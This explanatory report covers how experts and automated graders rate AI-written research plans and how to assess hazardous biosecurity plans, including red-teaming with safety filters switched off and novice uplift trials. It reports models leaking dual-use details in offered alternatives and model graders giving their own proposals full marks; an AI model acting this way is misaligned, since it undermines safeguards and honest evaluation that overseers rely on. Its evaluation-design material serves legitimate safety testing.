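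The study rated short hypotheses, which are much less detailed than research plans. One example concerns why borrowers repay group loans, for which all members are jointly responsible, more often than individual loans. The human hypothesis, that group members watch and press one another to pay, is a single sentence. Hypotheses like this contain no methods, materials or steps.

Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 took part. After a comprehension test and the removal of careless or incomplete responses, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. For each set, a scientist rated a hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. Feasibility meant that someone could design an experiment to test the hypothesis, which is a weaker requirement than being able to carry the experiment out.

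Only about 6% of the experts invited took part. They resembled those who did not in career length, publications, citations and earlier use of AI in research. That is reassuring, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

Average scores were near the middle of the scale in every field. Authors in the social sciences rated the AI hypotheses less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than authors in any other field did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the consensus in their training data and have less to draw on where theories compete. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Whatever the cause, poor ratings in the social sciences are no reason to expect equally poor ratings in biology.

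Medical researchers were the most willing to adopt the ideas, with willingness about 8% higher than social scientists' after adjusting for rated quality. Much of that gap came from senior social scientists, and it disappeared when the analysis let the effect of seniority vary by field. Senior scientists in general were more reluctant to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality no lower.

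The scientists cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than about whether it was feasible or novel. When they rated one idea a point higher than another on probability, they were 0.31 points more willing to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for a point of feasibility and 0.12 for a point of novelty. Biologists and medical researchers put more weight on probability than social scientists did. The reviewers in the 2024 study were much more impressed by novelty, perhaps because they were judging other people's projects rather than deciding how to spend their own time.

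Scientists also preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues used software to measure how closely each AI hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, with 1 meaning identical. For each 0.1 increase in similarity, scientists on average rated the AI hypothesis about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 higher for feasibility and about 0.32 lower for novelty. This may partly reflect good judgement, because many of the scientists had just tested their own hypothesis and found support for it, so a similar one was more likely to be true. But they were more willing to adopt a similar idea even when their scores for novelty, feasibility and probability were equal, which looks more like preference.

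All the models proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that something has no effect) than the human authors did. Proposals that rarely include this possibility will tend to be hopeful, which may be one reason AI ideas look better before anyone has tested them.

### Complete plans in medicine and physics

Expert ratings of complete biomedical plans are scarce. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) includes a biomedical benchmark called IdeaBench. IdeaBench uses the references of published papers and mixes generated ideas with the original paper's idea, so it tests ideas rather than plans.

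In *Leveraging AI Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Trial Proposals in Dermatology*, Tejasvi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to each write a seven-page proposal on treating psoriasis with ultraviolet light in patients with different skin colours. The prompt specified three aims and every section. Six physicians with research experience then scored these ten proposals and one written by people, without knowing which was which. They rated each proposal from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for comprehensiveness (how completely it covered the requested sections).

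All six physicians gave the human proposal full marks for accuracy and comprehensiveness. The best AI proposal, from ChatGPT-o1, averaged 3.5 for accuracy and 4.3 for comprehensiveness. The worst, from Llama 3.1, averaged 1.7 and 1.5. The models took between 20 seconds and about a minute and a half to write their proposals, while the human proposal took more than ten working days.

One human proposal is too few to represent human work. It also came last in a fixed order, and Tejasvi and colleagues think the physicians would have marked the AI proposals more harshly if they had seen it first. However, the prompt called for a page of preliminary data, which a model with no laboratory cannot have. The model could only cite other people's results, leave a gap or invent data, so the accuracy scores partly reflect an impossible request.

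People and models scored almost the same in a comparison of shorter plans in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave the title, background and goal of eight projects conceived by experts to three chatbots and, for each project, a researcher on the subject. This produced 32 one-page plans, each with a method section of under 300 words. Four reviewers, all co-authors of the paper, scored the plans from 1 to 5 on clarity, choice of methods, use of resources, and feasibility. The human-written plans averaged 3.52 and the AI-written plans 3.51.

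The reviewers preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, but the average ratings were similar because a few human plans were weak. The AI plans were rated slightly higher for clarity, and the human plans slightly higher for choice of methods. The AI plans were weakest on feasibility, and their timetables were often unrealistic. Blinding was imperfect, since the reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, sometimes because a plan looked "too clean".

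The two studies used different subjects, lengths and scales, so the full marks in dermatology do not conflict with the tie in physics. A one-page outline has fewer facts to get wrong and fewer sections to leave out than a seven-page proposal, so a good outline does not show that a model could write a sound full-length plan.

### Automated graders

Expert rating is slow and expensive, so many developers use a model instead. When Si and colleagues tested this in 2024, the best automated grader matched the experts' verdict on whether a proposal belonged in the top or bottom quarter 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The experts agreed with each other 56.1% of the time, so the grader's low score partly reflects how hard the task is.

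Bao and colleagues had far more ratings to compare. They gave three models the rubric the scientists had used, and no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure. A correlation of 0.35 means that the model's scores account for about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores. The models rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, even when the instructions encouraged extreme scores.

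The graders did better when choosing between two hypotheses, agreeing with the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but their choices changed when the investigators rephrased the question without changing its meaning. For comparison, Bao and colleagues found that two human reviewers of conference papers agree on which paper is better about 61% of the time. They also trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and in biology it reached 69% for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. Training can evidently teach a grader what scientists in a field tend to favour, presumably including their preference for familiar ideas.

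Automated graders are lenient as well as inaccurate. In the dermatology study, the models scored the proposals 1.9 points higher than the physicians did, on a scale that spans four points. They gave high marks to proposals that lacked entire sections, and seven of the ten models gave their own proposal full marks on both measures.

In physics, the AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers only on AI-written plans. Claude Opus 4.8 gave those plans an average of 4.47 and the human-written ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave averages of 4.41 and 3.47. Both graders' scores for the human-written plans were close to the human reviewers' scores. Liu and colleagues found no sign that either grader favoured models from its own company. Both graders gave ChatGPT's plans their highest marks, while the human reviewers gave those plans their lowest.

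Presentation explains part of the difference. Both graders gave the AI plans nearly perfect scores for clarity and structure, while the human plans received 3.75. The gap was smallest for choice of methods. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which compares AI judges with a human panel, reports that the judges come closest to human agreement on detail and clarity. AI judges have more trouble assessing novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

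The evidence that polish also sways human experts is weaker. The human reviewers in physics rated the AI plans only slightly higher on clarity, and some were suspicious of tidy plans. Polished plans will still score higher on a rubric that includes marks for structure, whoever applies it.

### Unrequested and hazardous plans

In most of these studies, a person had chosen the question. Bao and colleagues took their puzzles from the scientists' own papers, experts set the goals in physics, and the dermatology prompt listed the aims. The 2024 system chose its own ideas, but within an assigned topic and after thousands of attempts. A chatbot that volunteers a plan has no brief, and the user sees its first attempt. The published ratings therefore probably overstate the quality of the typical unrequested plan. They may be a better guide to what an agent produces during a long task, since an agent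 can also generate many candidates and discard most, as in Anthropic's enzyme search.

Some of the rating scales would need to change for unrequested plans. Comprehensiveness meant covering the sections that the prompt requested, but when a plan is unrequested, the prompt doesn't list any sections. Raters would first have to decide whether a few volunteered paragraphs count as a plan.

Ratings of harmless plans may also overstate the quality of the plans a model writes on hazardous subjects. A model that writes a good plan for a psoriasis trial could write a vague or incomplete one on a dangerous subject because of its safety training. None of these studies measured that effect.

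Average scores can also understate the risk, because a mediocre average can include an occasional plan that would work, and a single sound plan on a hazardous subject can matter more than many poor ones. In the 2024 study, individual novelty scores for AI proposals ranged from 1 to 10 and averaged 5.64. In dermatology, ten models given the same prompt produced proposals that ranged from poor to fairly good.

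The quality scores will also go out of date quickly. The 2024 proposals came from a model that is now more than two years old, and the physics plans came from mid-2025 models, so newer models may well write better plans. The habits of human raters should change more slowly, and they matter for hazardous plans too. A specialist who finds familiar ideas more feasible may overrate the danger of a plan close to their own work and underrate the danger of an unfamiliar plan that could cause the same harm.

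If a developer used a lenient grader to find sound and dangerous plans among many outputs, it would first produce false alarms, which specialists could rule out, though this would take time. Tightly bunched scores are a bigger problem because specialists could not use them to decide which plans to read first. A grader that overlooks missing sections also cannot distinguish a complete plan from a fragment. Before relying on such a grader, the developer would need to compare its scores with experts' scores for plans on hazardous subjects, which none of these studies did.

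## How to run an outside expert assessment

A hazardous plan takes more preparation to rate than a harmless one, because the raters have to judge danger as well as quality, and the text itself could do harm. A harmless, invented plan makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in some notes, and the reply also contains a plan for an experiment. The experiment would test whether lettuce seeds sprout faster on damp paper or on damp cotton wool, with 50 seeds on each, in an incubator at 35°C. The plan reads well but has a flaw that most people would miss. Many seeds sprout well in warmth, but most lettuce seeds hardly sprout above about 30°C, so both trays would probably stay bare. The developer wants six outside experts to assess the plan, and a good procedure should reveal the flaw.

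### Fix the questions first

"Is this a good plan?" combines several questions that can have opposite answers, so each needs its own score.

| Score | What the rater judges | In the lettuce plan |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | Whether the design could answer the question | Are 50 seeds on each surface enough? |
| Novelty beyond public sources | What a reader could not have found by searching | Has anyone published this comparison? |
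| Feasibility | Whether a particular kind of person could carry out the plan as written and get a result | Could an amateur with an incubator do it? |
| Potential for harm | How bad misuse would be if the plan worked | None |

Evaluators should not average these scores. A plan that scores 1 for feasibility and 5 for harm has the same average as a plan that scores 3 for both, but the two need different handling. Raters should also score harm on the assumption that the plan works, so that they don't count its weaknesses in both scores.

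Whether a plan is feasible depends on who tries to carry it out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) want developers to state which kind of person a test concerns. Their sample answer describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. A plan that such a group could not carry out might be routine for a university laboratory.

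Each point on a scale also needs a written description. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a feasibility scale from 0, for critical gaps or fundamental errors across several steps, to 3, for a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes. Its uplift scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights few experts in the world could offer.

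A detailed rubric is harder to prepare for unrequested plans because nobody knows their subject in advance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection describes a test of whether the company's new model helps novices plan something dangerous, and the rubric for that test covers a pathway that specialists already understand. A rubric for unrequested plans has to be general, which leaves more to each rater's judgement and makes the choice of raters more important.

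### Choosing the raters

Specialists who do the relevant kind of laboratory work are the best judges of quality and feasibility because they know which steps usually fail, and much of that knowledge is tacit. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward.

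Biosecurity specialists are better placed to score potential for harm because they know how people have misused biology and what stopped them. A bench specialist may see only a routine experiment, but a biosecurity specialist who has not worked in a laboratory for years may accept a well-written protocol without questioning it. The assessment therefore needs both, and each rater should score only the questions they are qualified to answer, though a panel of six may then provide only three scores per question.

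A larger panel makes the average rating more stable, but its main benefit is in finding errors. If each specialist has a one-in-six chance of noticing a particular flaw and they work independently, three specialists will all miss it 58% of the time, six 33% and twelve 11%. The real odds are probably worse, because people with the same training tend to miss the same flaws, so six raters from six laboratories are better than six from one.

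Whoever runs the panel then has to check each rater's identity, current expertise and likelihood of keeping hazardous text confidential. Strict vetting protects the material but shrinks the pool of raters, and in a narrow field it can exclude the few people who know the subject best. Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further, because the most qualified person may advise the developer, work for a competitor or have published the method the plan uses. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave nobody, so a workable rule is to exclude people with a direct financial stake and disclose any other connections.

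Developers often pay for assessments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, asks for-profit companies to cover its costs in some engagements and accepts no money in others. It discloses which applies and refuses any funding that depends on the results. *BioTIER* (2026), a question set that tests what models refuse to answer, received money from several AI firms and from philanthropic funders. According to its funding statement, the funders had no role in the content or analysis and did not review the manuscript. Such disclosures help readers, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the developer.

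*A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Assessors would then depend less on money from the company whose model they are assessing, although the industry as a whole would still be paying.

Who selects the raters may matter more than who pays them, because a developer who knows the field can guess who will be lenient. An evaluator or a public institute can choose the raters instead, but only if the developer agrees to an outside assessment. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop AI models, supports third-party assessments for their independence and extra expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer. Another body can sometimes require an assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its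 bioweapon filters off*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps oversee Anthropic can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but it has not done so.

### Limiting the information hazard

Every copy and every additional reader of a hazardous plan adds risk. Evaluators can limit who sees the plan and how much of it they see, but each restriction makes some errors harder to find.

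With secure viewing, raters read the whole plan on a locked-down computer or in a controlled room, and take no copies or notes away. They can see how the parts fit together, so their scores for quality and feasibility should be little affected. Novelty is harder to judge without access to the literature, and an ordinary web search would leave hazardous search terms on outside servers. Evaluators can put a library of papers on the same computer, but a plan will look more original than it is if the library lacks the paper it came from. Fixed hours and travel will also deter some of the busiest specialists.

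Evaluators can also split the plan so that no rater sees all of it. If six raters each receive a third, two people read each passage instead of six. For a flaw that each reader has a one-in-six chance of noticing, the chance that everyone misses it rises from 33% to 69%. Raters also can't catch a flaw that shows only when two passages are read together if nobody receives both. For example, one rater might see lettuce seeds on the materials list while another sees an incubator set to 35°C, which is too hot for most lettuce seeds to germinate.

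Redaction causes the same problem within a single page. If the evaluators replace "lettuce" with "a common vegetable", 35°C looks like a sensible choice, and even a lettuce grower will probably give the plan a good score. On a hazardous subject, anyone would want to black out the organism and the exact conditions first, but a specialist needs those details to judge feasibility. Removing names, places and suppliers interferes much less with that judgment. To measure the effect of redaction, evaluators can give one group the full version of a harmless plan and another group the redacted version, then compare the scores.

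For a seriously hazardous plan, the best compromise is probably to let a few vetted raters read the whole text securely. Other specialists can answer narrow questions about extracts, such as whether a particular temperature suits a particular seed. For a plan with little hazard, ordinary confidentiality is enough.

The marking materials need protection too, because a detailed rubric for a dangerous procedure is close to an answer key. Reflection worked with the company Nemesys Insights to design a rubric that would not itself be an information hazard.

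### Blinded controls

A score of 3.8 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same raters score other texts. Raters who know they are reading a suspicious AI output may also look harder for danger or mistakes. Both problems are reasons to include controls, which are comparison texts that raters score without knowing where they came from.

Raters also need to score several human-written plans on the same question, so that readers can tell how strict the raters are. If the model's plan and a horticulture student's plan both score 3.8, the model's plan is ordinary.

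Evaluators can check whether a volunteered plan understates what the model can do by comparing it with a plan the same model wrote on request. They need the requested plan anyway to separate the model's ability from its propensity.

A summary of the published literature provides a baseline for judging a plan's novelty and potential harm. If the plan contains little that is not in the summary, the model has added little information, although it may still have saved the reader time. Whoever compiles the summary should search as thoroughly as a determined reader would, because an incomplete summary makes plans look more original than they are. The summary cannot serve as a baseline for feasibility because it contains no procedure to carry out.

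Each control plan on a hazardous subject adds another hazardous document, and asking a scientist to write a dangerous plan only for comparison is hard to justify. Evaluators can use a harmless subject of similar difficulty instead, though raters may judge plans on that subject more strictly or more leniently.

Tests of requested plans already use some of these comparisons. In its 2024 study, RAND had the same team of experts score attack plans from groups with and without a language model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, some with Claude and some with only basic internet resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the results. Reflection compared its model with an existing one, Kimi K3. That comparison can show whether a new release adds to what people can already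 get, but two equally dangerous models would get similar scores.

Raters can test novelty more strictly by using their own unpublished work. In an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an expert at SecureBio gave the model a research aim and a set of samples and asked what to do next. The experiments it proposed largely matched a follow-up study that had not yet been published. The model could not have copied that study from a journal, but the follow-up may have been the obvious next step.

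Blinding often fails, as it did in the physics comparison, where reviewers correctly identified most of the AI plans. The texts should have the same format and similar lengths, and each rater should read them in a different random order. Evaluators should then ask raters to guess the source of each text, and should report how often the guesses were right.

It also helps to give the raters a harmless plan with a planted fatal error. If only one rater in six finds it, the panel's failure to find a fatal error in the real plan is weak evidence that the plan has none.

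### Score first, discuss afterwards

Raters should record their scores and reasons before they hear anyone else's, because it is harder to call a plan hopeless after a senior colleague has called it sound.

Suppose the six raters give the lettuce plan 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1 for feasibility. The mean is 3.8 and the median is 4, so the plan looks good and in need of only minor changes. But the rater who gave it a 1 grows lettuce for a living, and she correctly explains in her written comment that almost nothing will sprout at 35°C, so the plan will fail.

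The median doesn't reflect her objection, because it would be 4 whether she had given the plan a 1 or a 4. Including her score lowers the mean from 4.4 to 3.8, but a reader could easily attribute that to one harsh rater, and an analyst who removed outliers would delete the only accurate score.

Discussion should therefore start with the reasons for the unusual scores. The panel can check the grower's claim in a seed supplier's germination guide within minutes. The panel should not vote on it, because she would lose by five to one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that majority voting can suppress legitimate dissent, and that leaving the decision to one person can give that person too much influence. In their sample of good reporting, graders who disagree have a short discussion and drop any question they still cannot agree on. Dropping a question does limited damage in a test with dozens of them,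 but a panel assessing a single plan would lose its most important finding.

A lone dissenter can also be wrong. Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1. Two considered it comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist, which matches a 3 on Anthropic's uplift scale. The third gave it 0 and, according to the card, found the model a very weak assistant. Without more detail, readers cannot tell whether this expert spotted errors that the others missed, worked on a harder problem or asked less useful questions.

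For the lettuce plan, the report could say:

Before discussion, six raters scored the plan's feasibility 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The rater who gave the 1 said the seeds would not sprout at the stated temperature, and a published guide confirmed this. All six then scored the plan 1 as written. They scored it 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 with a lower temperature, which would correct the error.

The corrected scores matter most for biosecurity, because a plan that fails only because of one wrong number is close to working. A single scale can hide this. Anthropic reserves the lowest feasibility score for errors across several steps, so a rater might give the lettuce plan a 2, which allows for "narrow gaps", even though it would produce nothing. It is clearer to record the number of fatal errors and the skill needed to correct them. Graders have already counted such errors. According to *Section 2*, an outside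 summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the results included the average number of critical failures in each virology protocol.

When a plan covers a hazardous subject, describing its fatal error in a public report would help a reader correct it. The public version should state only that a rater found a fatal error and the panel confirmed it, with the details kept in a restricted annex.

### Current practice

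Developers and evaluators already use experts in several ways, but few of their published methods combine independent scoring, blinding and controls.

| Assessment | Who judged | What they judged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Three staff scientists | Their own conversations with the model | GPT-5.4 and earlier tests |
| Anthropic, expert red-teaming | Internal and external panels | Scenarios they developed with the model | Previous Claude model |
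| Anthropic, tabletop exercise | Independent experts | Plans from five teams using the model | Specialist and generalist teams |
| RAND, automated grading | A language model | Laboratory protocols from 11 models | Human experts' scores |

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Three of its scientists, all with doctorates and a combined 36 years of hands-on experience in virology and microbiology, spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. They reported their findings in words rather than scores.

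Open conversation can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric. The three scientists noticed that when the model declined a risky request and offered a safer alternative, the alternative occasionally still contained dual-use information. A test that counted only refusals would have missed this. But readers cannot tell how far the scientists agreed or whether other experts would have reached the same view. The model also tended to refuse questions in the specialist fields of two of the scientists, so those two learned least about their own fields.

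SecureBio addressed the refusal problem in its later assessment of another OpenAI model. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes manual tests on a version without learned refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method. Under SecureBio's published rules, a developer sees the report in advance and can mark confidential business information but cannot remove unfavourable findings.

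System cards rely heavily on expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help from a model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's experts rated scenarios that they had developed with the model. They knew exactly where the model's help had failed, but they also knew the source of what they were rating, and their feasibility scores partly measured their own contribution. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, estimates that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts. It agrees with Anthropic's overall conclusion but objects that the company disclosed no third-party assessment of the chemical and biological risks. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the same system card, argues that its evaluation of the most serious capabilities has drifted from formal tests to "vibe checks".

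The card also describes a tabletop exercise with a stronger design. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Independent experts graded the plans. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

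Anthropic and its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, conclude that generalists with a model largely overcome their lack of expertise. That is plausible, but the graders may have missed differences that would matter in a laboratory. Every team had the model, so we can't tell from the scores how much it contributed. The defensive task was a good choice, though, because the graders could read complete plans with much less risk.

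Automated grading would cost less than expert grading and expose fewer people to hazardous text. In the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 11 models write instructions for common laboratory techniques and used a language model to grade the instructions. In preliminary tests, the grader matched human experts who applied the same rubrics, but the investigators said they would need a more rigorous study to be sure.

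RAND has since refined the approach. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) still call expert graders the gold standard. Their best method, which uses a single rubric, reduced the autograder's error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with RAND's baseline graders. It performed at least as well as a small group of people who were not experts.

These results are better than those for automated grading of research ideas, probably because a common technique has known steps that a rubric can list. There may be no such list for an unrequested plan. Even a grader that checks a plan against expected steps could miss the error in the lettuce plan, which has all the right steps but one wrong temperature. So automated graders are more useful for sorting large numbers of outputs than for clearing a particular plan.

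### When a report says "rated by experts"

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with feedback from 23 outside specialists. Several of its 28 reporting criteria apply directly to expert ratings. A developer should state how many graders it used, their qualifications and affiliations, and how it recruited them. It should describe their instructions and say whether they were blind to the source, how many graded each item and how they resolved disagreements. It should also report a measure of agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For a single plan, such a statistic means little, so it is better to print every score.

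Developers' reports have often left out details of this kind. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard. Of the 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven. None included an example test question or stated what results would have overturned its conclusions. The reports also varied from test to test. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

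These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported the same score for o3 and an earlier model on a multiple-choice virology test. When SecureBio ran the harder version it recommends, o3 did clearly better than the earlier model. Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, and their impression is that reporting has become more detailed over time.

The first version of STREAM covers fixed sets of test questions, and both McCaslin and colleagues and Reed and colleagues leave out red-teaming and uplift trials, the tests in which experts judge open-ended plans. A developer could therefore follow the standard closely and still report little about these tests. STREAM also measures how well a developer describes a test, not how good the test is, so a full account of a poor panel would score well.

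For a hazardous plan, readers need to know how much of the text each rater saw, for how long, and whether they could search the literature. They also need to know who selected and paid the raters, which controls the raters scored, which version of the model wrote the plan, and which safeguards it had. The report should not group employees and outsiders together as "experts".

Some of this information will have to stay confidential. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as hazardous data sets. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give the withheld details to an independent body, which then states publicly what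 it has checked.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* shows how an outside assessment can work, although it covers AI research rather than biology. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every conclusion in its review that relied on non-public evidence. A biosecurity panel could do the same, so that readers know which of its ratings they can check themselves.

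## Whether a well-rated plan works in the laboratory

Experts can find some errors by reading a plan, but others appear only when somebody follows it. The lower-temperature version of the lettuce experiment earned high marks for feasibility, but a gardener who tried it could still get no seedlings in either tray. The incubator's fan might dry out the paper over a weekend. The gardener might take "damp" to mean soaking wet, which starves the seeds of air. The seeds might come from a packet that had been stored in a hot shed for three summers.

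An experienced grower would press the paper with a thumb, check the date on the packet and sow a few spare seeds as a test. The plan mentions none of these steps, because people who know a craft well rarely think to write them down. Each mistake also leaves the same bare trays, so the gardener has to work out which one to fix.

Small risks add up quickly in a long plan. If a trained person gets each step right 90% of the time, they will complete a ten-step plan in a single run about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A novice who gets each step right 70% of the time will complete it about 3% of the time. If both can repeat each failed step once, their chances rise to about 90% and 39%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much depends on troubleshooting, which works only if people notice that a step has failed.

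### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with real laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant experience spent up to eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The tasks ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA.

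The investigators randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Participants received an objective for each task and a list of available materials, some of them irrelevant, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

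Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

The models seemed to help more with single tasks. In the model group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended regularly, but that comparison leaves out everyone who gave up.

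Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any positive effect at 85.5%. This is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned in advance, but the participants' progress also suggests a benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages that the investigators tracked, the share of participants who reached the stage was larger in the model group.

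The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Theories of tacit knowledge did not always predict which tasks participants would find difficult. Growing cells requires clean technique and an eye for healthy cells, which people normally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it on their own. Completion rates for assembling DNA and producing the virus were far below expectations. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Their users requested materials sooner than the internet group did but were no more likely to request the right ones.

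Manual skill did matter elsewhere. On the second day, the investigators relaxed the entry requirement for later tasks because so few participants could measure liquids accurately. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think the models had helped them less, while participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

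The trial probably made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into a complete project. It made other things harder, because participants could work only in four-hour sessions, had four hours of training in using models, and could not study at home. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

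### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work that needs only a computer. In the study, by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, novices worked on questions and coding tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. On seven of the eight sets, novices who could consult several models did better than those who had only the internet.

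With help from models, novices' adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so they rise faster than accuracy.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to Reflection, virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require images. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models. Experts, who could look things up but not use models or ask colleagues, scored 22.2%.

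An expert score of 22% is compatible with experts being right about most individual statements, because the marking is strict. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a person scores only by identifying every correct one. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get a five-statement question fully right about 24% of the time.

Novices with models also outscored experts on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but scored lower than experts on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, took most of the written tests, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Each answered many questions, but ten people cannot represent novices in general. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so time pressure may have lowered their scores.

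Zhang and colleagues report that the best model working alone outscored novices assisted by models on most of the tests with results for both. They also cite an earlier finding that the leading model of 2025 beat 94% of expert virologists on the virology test, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

Scores have risen since. SecureBio found that a pre-release model set a new record on the virology test. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested.

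Refusals make some of these scores hard to compare. SecureBio found that two older models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two other tests but scored higher than the pre-release model on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 60 questions out of 100 and gets 24 of the other 40 right, its score is either 24% or 60%, depending on how the evaluator counts refusals. The 60% may overstate the model's ability, because the questions it refused may have been harder.

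### Why the two results differ

The two studies used largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so newer models do not explain the difference. The small size of the laboratory trial explains only part of it. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.16, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, a ratio of roughly 3.5, but the upper limit of the trial's interval for that ratio is 2.62.

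Experts write the test questions, using the right terms and including the correct statements among the options. But beginners in the laboratory had to describe problems they did not understand, often without knowing which details mattered. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A good test score may therefore be a better guide to how much a model would help a trained virologist than to how much it would help a beginner.

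The two studies also differed in their participants. Some participants in the computer study had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were novices in biology but not in using AI. In the laboratory trial, however, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Practice in writing prompts may matter more than the amount of use, but neither study tested this directly.

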